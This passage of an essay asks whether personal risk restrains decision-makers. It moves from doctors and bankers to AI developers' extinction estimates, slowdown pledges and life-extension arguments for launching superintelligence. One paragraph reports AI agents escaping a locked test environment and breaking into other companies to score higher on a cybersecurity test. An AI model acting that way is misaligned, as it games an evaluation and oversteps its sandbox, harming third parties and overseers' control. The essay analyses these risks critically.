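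Doctors who imagined bearing the risk themselves were 13 or 14 percentage points more likely to choose the deadlier option. In Medical Xpress' *Doctors recommend different treatments for patients than for themselves* (2011), Ubel suggests that they found the thought of living with the side effects more upsetting when imagining their own bodies. He says that people in the team's research thought being paralysed or having a colostomy was better than dying, so the doctors may have been making a mistake by their own values. Or they may have known their own preferences and been reluctant to impose them on a stranger, for whom the conventional advice is to stay alive.

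The doctors were imagining an illness, and real patients might choose differently. The survey still suggests that an outside adviser might have found it easier to tell Rush to stop diving, because the adviser would not have lost a company.

### Bankers who stood to lose their own money

Most participants in the financial experiments had only a few dollars at stake, whereas bankers have sometimes stood to lose everything they owned. Changes in the law have altered how much they could lose.

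In nineteenth-century New England, a banker's creditors could take much of the property his wife had brought to the marriage. The states later passed laws protecting a wife's property, but only for couples who married afterward. Two bankers could therefore have different amounts at stake because they married at different times. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran used this difference to compare banks between 1867 and 1880 in *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021).

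Banks whose managers had married under the new laws relied more on borrowed money, and were more likely to break lending rules and to keep renewing loans that borrowers couldn't repay. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The differences were largest when the banker's wife was relatively rich, as one would expect if the protected property was the cause. Bankers who married later could differ in other ways, but it is harder to think of a difference that would matter mainly for men with rich wives. The extra risk did not seem to bring more investment to the surrounding counties, so the cautious bankers were apparently not holding back useful lending.

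The heads of large American banks before the 2008 financial crisis also had fortunes at stake, but this did not make them careful. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz, in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), studied nearly a hundred banks. They found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives' interests were more closely tied to the shareholders', and some evidence that they did worse. The chief executives didn't sell their shares as the crisis approached, and lost an average of about $30 million each.

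*The Wages of Failure* (2010), by Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann, disputes the idea that bank executives' losses in the 2008 crisis left them worse off. It calculates that the top five executives at Bear Stearns took about $1.4 billion out of the firm in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and that those at Lehman Brothers took about $1 billion. This weakens the 2008 case as a test of exposure, at least for those two firms, because by the time they collapsed, their executives had been paid well for years of risk-taking and could not lose the money they had already taken out.

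Shares and personal liability also create different incentives. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and owes depositors 95, leaving 5 for shareholders. It can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 20. If the gamble succeeds, the shareholders have 15. If it fails, they have nothing, and the depositors or the government bear the rest of the loss. The shareholders end up with 7.5 on average, so they prefer the gamble to keeping their 5, although it loses money overall. But if they had to pay up to 10 from their own pockets when the bank couldn't repay its depositors, a failure would leave them with −10. Their average would fall to 2.5, so they would refuse the gamble.

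A chief executive with many shares is in much the same position as the first set of shareholders, while a New England banker married under the old rules was closer to the second. The two banking studies are therefore consistent. Exposure to losses made bankers more careful, but a stake in both gains and losses did not, especially when someone else bore the worst of the losses.

### From losing money to dying

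These effects are modest. The gap is 0.14 to 0.22 standard deviations in Congress and about 0.3 in the opposite direction among Ubel's doctors. In ordinary financial experiments, it is close to zero. The studies suggest that exposure changes a minority of decisions. It is most likely to make deciders more cautious when they can avoid the loss by holding back and give up little by doing so, as members of Congress did when they voted no.

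Experiments with small gambles are the weakest evidence of how people behave when they could die. The stakes are trivial, and the experimenter tells participants the odds, so the results can't show whether personal exposure helps people estimate a risk correctly. A physicist or a submersible pilot has to make that estimate himself, and Slotin, Nedelin and Rush probably made it incorrectly.

The banking studies involve potentially ruinous losses and outcomes that nobody could look up beforehand, but ruin differs from death because a bankrupt banker can start again or live on his wife's money. The prospect of death might therefore restrain people more than the prospect of ruin, if they thought both equally likely. But the bank heads who kept their shares in 2008 show that a large personal stake doesn't correct a mistaken belief that the danger is small, and there is no obvious reason why a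 threat to their lives would have corrected it.

The study of Congress comes closest to testing the effect of fear of death, although the lives at risk were those of the members' sons. The members also had much better information about the danger than Rush did. More than 400,000 Americans died in battle in the four wars, and newspapers printed their names, whereas nobody had died in a carbon-fibre submersible at the Titanic before June 2023.

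## What AI developers say about their own danger and what they have done

Nobody has died in an AI takeover either, so developers who estimate the chance of one have no past deaths to base it on. Some of them still think the risk is far higher than Slotin, Nedelin or Rush seem to have thought theirs was. A developer who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction is also estimating at least a 10 percent chance that his own industry's work will kill him. People who hold such views have kept building AI, and in 2026 many of them also began asking for ways to slow it down.

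### What the estimates mean

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The statement gives no probability, so people who put the risk at 1 in 1,000 and people who put it at 1 in 2 could both have signed it honestly.

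Developers have also given figures, several of which appear in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, but the figures measure different things.

| Who | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (2025) | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Up to 20% | Human extinction, with no date attached |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic (September 2026) | Above 10% | Human extinction within ten years |

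Amodei's 25 percent is the largest number in the table, but it may imply the least personal danger, because things could go very badly for the world, through a dictatorship or a terrible war, without killing him. If one in five of these outcomes killed him, his chance of dying from one would be 5 percent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and writes that the right choices can make the risks very small.

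The figure from Hubinger, who leads a team working on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), is much easier to interpret. Ten percent over a decade is about 1 percent a year, several times the ordinary annual risk of death for an American in his thirties. A mistaken belief that disaster was unlikely explains much of what Slotin, Nedelin and Rush did, but it can't explain the conduct of anyone who believes the risk is as high as Hubinger says.

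The figure isn't unusual in his field. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) describes a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He was speaking for himself, and a safety researcher may mostly hear from colleagues who share his worries.

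Nobody can check these numbers against past AI takeovers, because there have been none. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that plenty of serious researchers put the risk far lower, and some put it at effectively zero. According to Axios, 10 percent can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty. A developer who uses it that way may not be as alarmed as a passenger who hears that one flight in ten will crash.

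### Whether the warnings are marketing

Hubinger published his figure about ten weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and many people took his post for either a blunder or a deliberate attempt to frighten people. On the second view, a company advertises its product's power by saying the product could end the world. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes similar timing in June, when Anthropic called on the leading labs to slow down or pause a few days after reportedly filing confidentially for its share sale.

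The dates don't support the charge that AI companies invented these fears. Amodei was working on the risks of AI in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. According to openparliament.ca, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Canadian parliamentarians that the concerns go back decades, though he allowed that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate them to promote a product. The warnings have also brought the companies trouble that advertisers would not want, including Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

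Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The warning is weak evidence of what the company believes, because American law requires companies to disclose their risks before selling shares, and their lawyers have good reason to list even remote ones.

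A sincere warning can still be good for business. According to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it was delaying its next model, and its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading. Shares move for many reasons, so one morning's price is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a heavy loss. If caution can raise a company's share price, outsiders can't tell from the caution alone whether its leaders are afraid.

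### Slowing down

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a locked test environment. They had broken into at least two other companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as calling it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". He said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training its models.

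Altman had already spent years exposed to whatever danger AI posed, and he had signed the extinction statement in 2023. Like the drivers who put down their phones after a text message, he seems to have responded when something made him think about the risk. But a company whose software breaks into other businesses also has to worry about lawsuits and new regulation, so he may not have been reacting out of fear for his own life.

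A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,386 signatures according to its website. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means holding back so that safety work can keep up. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary. They didn't ask their own employers to slow down immediately. They also wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

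Employees risked fairly little by signing, because some of their leaders signed too, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The number of signatories is still good evidence that concern about losing control of AI extends well beyond a few safety teams.

Jacob Coxon gave up more. After three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, he announced on 8 September that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it and were "locked in a race to get there first". According to Axios' *Scoop*, he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He still had a financial stake in the industry through his OpenAI shares.

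Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right, that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The two men faced the same danger and largely agreed about it. Hubinger, who stayed in his job, thought Anthropic was trying its best, while Coxon, who left, thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision by themselves. They disagreed about what a worried person should do, and a stronger fear of dying wouldn't settle that.

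Coxon's own restraint could do little to lower the risk, because Anthropic could replace him. Most of his influence came from the announcement, which more than 100 million people saw.

Four days later, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. Altman agreed the same day and promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right". The head of Google DeepMind also agreed, according to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

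Anthropic had been preparing to speak before Coxon resigned, so the outcry over him does not fully explain the timing. Fortune (2026) quotes a post from around the start of September in which the company promised to say more about pacing "in the coming weeks". The article also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the temporary slowdowns after the summer's break-ins but objected to companies deciding case by case when to slow down. He wanted pacing that was predictable and that outsiders could verify.

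### The six-week delay

Anthropic's largest step came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

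Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on improving future models. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Amodei wants a law requiring a similar wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at every company.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, and much of the progress that would have gone into the model in November will go into it in January. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

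The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept it up. Lifland's group predicts that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei wrote in September of gaining "even an extra year or two".

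These forecasts model something that has never happened, and two of the estimates use the same model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. They still allow a rough estimate of the delay's benefit. Suppose an extra year of preparation would halve a 10 percent risk of extinction, with each day helping equally. Three days would then lower the risk by about 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,400. Few people would reorganise a company to reduce their own risk of death by that much. But across eight billion people, the same reduction would save more than three million lives on average, so anyone with even a modest concern for strangers should think the delay well worth it. The calculation is generous because it assumes that no rival gets there first.

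Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop the car. He first took Amodei to be proposing a speed of 50, but after reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised this to 85.

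### Carrying on

On 28 August, soon after its summer pause, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than any it had released, Nolan reported in September. A month later it launched a new personal assistant at its developers' conference. While Altman was on stage, the *New York Times* published a report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins. Altman said he would delay selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Meanwhile, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, according to Basu.

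Anthropic raised more than $81 billion on 19 November in the largest public share offering ever, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Investors who pay that much expect the company to remain among the leading AI developers.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it wrote for itself, had committed it to pausing on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. The Next Web reports that the company abandoned a unilateral commitment from this policy in February 2026. It still decided to delay training that November, which shows that it could hold back without the commitment. But a voluntary delay lasts only as long as the company wants it to, and the commitment would have mattered most when stopping was expensive. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That leaves the judgement to people who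 would lose a great deal by reaching that conclusion. Leaving Rush to decide whether to inspect his hull created the same problem.

Companies have also resisted some outside controls. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator and prominent critic of the industry, who says tech companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states, including Massachusetts, for mandatory third-party audits. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments had yet to require. Lobbying against mandatory audits is hard to reconcile with asking governments to restrain every company, though a company could honestly want audits and still dislike a particular bill.

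On 29 September, seventeen days after the calls to slow down, Amodei, Musk and executives from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and make a board committee responsible for the results. The accord is voluntary, and none of the layers limits how fast a company may develop AI.

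Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Better monitoring could still reduce the danger at any pace of development, and an auditor might find a fault that a hurried team had missed. OceanGate never had an independent body check its submersible's hull. But auditors a company admits voluntarily have little power if it ignores them.

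### Why they say they go on

Developers most often say that somebody else would build the technology if they didn't. Marks named commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors as the reasons companies continue. Amodei applies the argument to governments as well as companies, writing that pausing is both infeasible and undesirable and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first. American officials say the same, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who argued in September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

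Coxon accepted that the pressure was real but said it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps people justify pushing ahead. Krueger thinks developers want somebody to defuse the race and wrongly assume that nobody can. Advanced AI needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, so governments could slow everyone by controlling who gets them. Lifland's group proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Nobody knows whether China would agree, but the plan at least addresses the objection that a pause means giving up the lead.

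Anthropic adds that a careful company in the lead is better than a careless one. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, it calls building a technology it considers potentially dangerous "a calculated bet" that depends on powerful AI "coming regardless". Amodei hopes for what he calls a race to the top, in which safety helps a company recruit and sell, so competitors copy it. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. He writes that the effect is strongest when Anthropic is in the lead, but admits that leading also speeds up the field.

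Mowshowitz (2026) centres his reply, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on that admission. He argues that by racing towards superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic encourages its rivals to race on both. He believes that even Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate, which would make this a bad bargain. He also notes that a company in second place can still set an example.

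The dispute affects what a frightened developer should do. Suppose the risk of extinction would be 20 percent without Anthropic. If the company's influence on its rivals lowers the risk to 18 percent, an employee who cares only about staying alive has a reason to keep working there. If the competition it creates raises the risk to 22 percent, the same employee has a reason to leave. Outsiders therefore can't infer that someone building AI is unafraid, because he may think building it is the safest thing he can do. If he enjoys the work and owns shares in the company, he also has other reasons to want to believe this.

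Some developers also argue that safety research needs powerful AI. Nolan reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic hope to use more capable models to find ways of making later models safe, an idea Pachocki had just put forward. Lifland's group calls such plans nebulous and doubts that they would produce a reliable method within a year or two. Pachocki himself wrote the same week that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

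A developer who expects AI to lengthen his life has a selfish reason to hurry as well as one to be careful. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself has survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He mentions his own body in the September essay to explain why he wants AI soon. Critics who want a pause can accept these benefits, since most of them would still be available later, though not to people who die in the meantime.

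Krueger mentions two motives that companies don't put in their essays. One is the desire to make a lot of money. The other is that some people in the industry would welcome AI replacing humanity as the next step in evolution, a view he says they have often expressed publicly. Someone who sincerely held this view wouldn't see extinction as a loss, so being exposed to it wouldn't restrain them. Nobody has measured how common the view is among decision-makers at these companies.

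The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement that Amodei signed, publicly criticised his company in *The MisAnthropic Statement* the day before its shares went on sale. The statement says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and using "safety branding" to attract investors and employees, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Nobel laureates and winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics.

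The signatories agree more about Anthropic than about AI. Nate Soares, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to go faster. Some signatories run AI companies. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of how large the danger is. The accusation that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings is better supported, because much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own account of what it is building and why it might be dangerous.

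### Fear among other motives

People who think the danger is intolerable are less likely to be working at these companies. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, both with public warnings. Others never applied, so a count of resignations would miss them.

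Departures can make a workforce look less worried even if nobody changes their mind. If half of a company's researchers put the risk at 20 percent and half at 2 percent, their average estimate is 11 percent. If a quarter of the worried half and a twentieth of the others leave each year, the average among those remaining falls to about 8 percent after three years.

Marks's remark about senior employees suggests that this account is incomplete, at least at Anthropic, which has always recruited people who worry about AI. People also move the other way. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, returned in September 2026 to join its board and safety committee. He wrote at the time that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if companies build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die.

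Public statements are an incomplete guide to what employees thought in earlier years. In 2024 a group of current and former staff complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Shares also discourage employees from speaking out, because those waiting for shares to vest have a reason to stay and say nothing until then, and those who already own them have a reason to hope the company does well. Researchers who leave also lose the prestige of working at the centre of an important project.

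It is very hard to tell how much the developers' own exposure has influenced them. Researchers could compare members of Congress who had draft-age sons with members who had daughters, but extinction would kill everyone, so there are no unexposed AI executives to compare with the exposed ones. Huang and Amodei, for example, are equally exposed, though they differ in what they believe and what they sell. Fear of dying could explain the steps taken since July, but so could worry about their children or strangers, or a company's desire to avoid harsh regulation or look responsible before selling its shares.

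Some developers may not think they are fully exposed. In a 2016 profile in *The New Yorker*, Altman described his preparations for a disaster, which included guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur that he could fly to. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023 that they would build a bunker before releasing AI of human-level ability. In her account, he worried about what governments might do to get hold of it. A shelter could help its owners survive a war over AI or a pandemic created with AI, and could weaken their reasons for preventing either. It would be much less useful against a superintelligence that was trying to kill them. When an interviewer asked Altman about bunkers in 2023, he said he had some structures, but that none of it would help if AI went wrong.

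## Whether a self-interested AI developer would accept the gamble

A developer who cares only about staying alive has to compare the risk of dying from AI with the certainty of eventually dying without it. If superintelligence could slow or reverse ageing, he might choose to build it even if he thought it quite likely to kill him, and even if he had no rivals and could stop whenever he liked. Like a ruler who keeps fighting a war he is losing, he would be gambling for resurrection, in his case to avoid dying of old age.

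The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without surgery the disease will soon kill him, and a successful operation would give him many more years. Bostrom thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, because refusing to play Russian roulette keeps a person safe, while about 170,000 people a day would go on dying if no one built superintelligence.

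### The 97 percent limit

Bostrom starts with an average person who has 40 years left to live. He assumes a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that rate, people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

If x is the probability that launching the system immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

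(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

If success would give the average person about 1,400 more years of life instead of 40, the gamble raises life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe is below about 97 percent. At a risk of 50 percent, for example, the average person could expect 700 more years. If success would give people only 60 more years, the limit falls to one third.

The general formula is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

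where m₀ and m₁ are the annual risks of death without superintelligence and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life in each case. Someone with a constant annual risk m lives for 1/m more years on average, so if quality stays the same, the limit is 1 minus the years left without superintelligence divided by the years left after success. If life after success were also twice as good, the limit in the 60-year case would double to two thirds.

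The formula gives different limits for developers of different ages.

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk if success gives 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk if success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (an older developer) | 98.9% | 57.1% |
| 40 (Bostrom's average person) | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| 55 (a younger developer) | 96.1% | 26.7% |

The older developer accepts more risk because he has less to lose, though his age hardly matters when success would bring 1,400 years of life. All six limits are higher than Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go very badly, so on this calculation a developer could believe the industry's warnings and still want to launch.

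### When waiting pays

So far the developer has had to choose between launching now and never launching. Without rivals, he could also wait while researchers made the system safer, though he might die of something else in the meantime. Roughly speaking, he should wait another year if that would reduce the risk from AI by more than his chance of dying during the year.

In Bostrom's model, safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. The developer should launch once the risk has fallen to

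(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which the risk is falling. If he has 40 years left and safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, this threshold is 19 percent. Starting from a risk of 50 percent, he would wait 9.4 years to reach it. The older developer in the table would launch at 38 percent, after two and a half years, and the younger one at 14 percent, after twelve.

Slow progress on safety doesn't necessarily justify a long wait. With a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, Bostrom's average person should launch at once, because waiting would reduce the risk too little. At 50 percent a year he should wait 3.9 years, and at 90 percent a year 1.7 years, because the work is soon done.

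Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a system is ready, when researchers can test it and use it to help them. He therefore suggests developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing before releasing it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one version of the model, where the system is available today and carries a 20 percent risk, the best pause is about 16 months.

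These waiting times are probably too short for most developers. Bostrom assumes a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which gives people an average of 40 more years. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, and a 35-year-old in a rich country has a risk of around 0.2 percent. Suppose a developer of that age thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing him and safety work removes a tenth of that risk each year. Waiting a year would lower his risk from AI by 1 percentage point, but he would face a 0.2 percent chance of dying from something else in the meantime. If his ordinary risk of death then rose by 8 percent a year as he aged, he would do best to wait about ten years. With Bostrom's constant 2.5 percent, he would launch immediately. Bostrom says that longer delays can make sense for young and healthy people, but his tables are for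 the average person.

### Whether 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40

The 97 percent limit also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year, and many people care less about distant benefits. If the developer values each year 3 percent less than the one before, 40 more years are worth about 18 years at full value, and 1,400 are worth only about 33. The highest risk he would accept then falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. Discounting usually makes him wait longer too. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best delay for Bostrom's average person rises from eight months to 2.6 years. But if life after success would be much better as well as longer, discounting can favour an earlier launch.

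Extra years may also matter less to someone who already has many. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He accounts for this with a health economics formula in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. Applied to the simple choice, without discounting, the formula makes 1,400 years worth 14 times as much as 40, so the highest acceptable risk of death is still 93 percent. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss but accept a 90 percent chance of death for a 10 percent chance of 1,400 years. Economists fitted the formula to choices about ordinary lifespans, so it is a poor guide to what anyone would risk for a life twenty times longer.

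### Getting richer and living longer

Economic growth would be a much weaker reason to take the risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers an AI that would raise economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone when it was switched on. The highest acceptable risk depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption improves a person's life by the same amount, but when it is 2 or 3, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed.

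| γ | Highest acceptable risk if AI only raises growth | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With γ at 3, even an AI that immediately made everyone infinitely rich would justify an extinction risk of only 2.6 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds very little tolerance for this risk when extra consumption loses its value so quickly. Halving the death rate, which in Jones's model means living for 200 years instead of 100, would justify a much larger risk. A person who wants to stay alive can weigh a lower chance of dying from cancer directly against a higher chance of dying from AI.

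Jones's calculation is for a planner who counts everyone's welfare, but a selfish person would reason in much the same way, because the calculation treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of death for each person. Rich people gain less from extra consumption, so Jones expects them to be less willing to gamble for it. To accept the gamble, a billionaire who runs an AI company would therefore need to expect better health or a longer life, or want something other than consumption, such as fame. In slides for a 2025 talk, Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are less averse to risk than other people, which would put them nearer the top row.

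Even a developer who would accept the gamble has a selfish reason to improve the odds first. In the slides *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million that American policymakers typically use as the value of preventing one death. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. He ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk and how well spending would reduce it. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of national income, even for people who cared nothing about future generations. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was small or the spending would have done little good.

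### Taking the risk without hoping for a longer life

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, shows that a developer might take the risk even without hoping to live longer as a result. In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), she imagines someone deciding whether to release the largest model yet built. He thinks there is a 1 percent chance that this is the model that threatens humanity. He cares a great deal about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as his career, so he counts the risk as an expected loss of less than a tenth of his career. Cancelling the project would damage his career more than that, so he goes ahead.

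Each such decision can look reasonable while the total risk becomes large. If he makes the same choice about 50 models in a row, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 40 percent.

Grace also points out that the catastrophe might come decades after the decision. Bostrom's model assumes that a failed launch kills everyone immediately, which makes the developer as exposed as possible. If the disaster instead came 30 years later, a developer with 40 years left would lose only ten of them and could enjoy the system's earnings until then, while an older developer might lose nothing. Grace adds that people have even less reason to hold back if they expect others to build such systems anyway.

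### Objections to the life-extension argument

Nobody knows whether superintelligence could let people live for 1,400 years, but the argument holds even if this is unlikely. If a developer thinks a safe superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of giving him 1,400 years and would otherwise leave him with 40, it would give him 176 years on average. He would then accept any risk of death below 77 percent.

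A stronger objection is that he may not need superintelligence to live longer. Bostrom accepts that an anti-ageing breakthrough from ordinary medicine, or from less capable AI, could justify a much longer delay. If people became confident that such a breakthrough was coming, waiting 50 years for safer AI could put them at less risk than waiting ten years does today. A selfish developer with no rivals might therefore do better to use the AI he already has for medical research. The model also equates failure with death. If the developer thought a failed launch might leave him alive under a cruel and permanent tyranny, he would accept less risk.

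Real developers also care about other people. Bostrom considers an old man who would benefit from an early launch but wants a delay for the sake of his grandchildren. He replies that young people also love their parents and grandparents, who have less time to wait, so the two effects might roughly cancel out. This is plausible for people already alive, since living grandchildren would also gain from longer lives. But the argument doesn't cover a developer's wish for humanity to continue, because extinction would end humanity and his own death from old age would not. For a developer who discounts the future at 3 percent, valuing humanity's survival as much as the 40 years he has left lowers the highest risk he would accept from 44 percent to 28 percent.

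A reader raised a similar objection in a comment on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writing that ordinary people want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have these preferences. He thought the wish for the world to continue belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction, and that AI might help people understand the world better.

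Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that most people would take the deal. He expects that most, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would think the question was mad. The model implies that Häggström, at 58, should want an earlier launch than a younger man, but he finds the case for speed abhorrent. He also thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

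Bostrom replied to a similar complaint in the comments by saying that a doctor can explain the risks of surgery and leave the decision to the patient. But a patient who accepts surgery risks only his own life, whereas a developer would be deciding for eight billion people. A purely selfish developer wouldn't care about their consent, so this objection wouldn't deter him, though it gives other people a reason to stop him.

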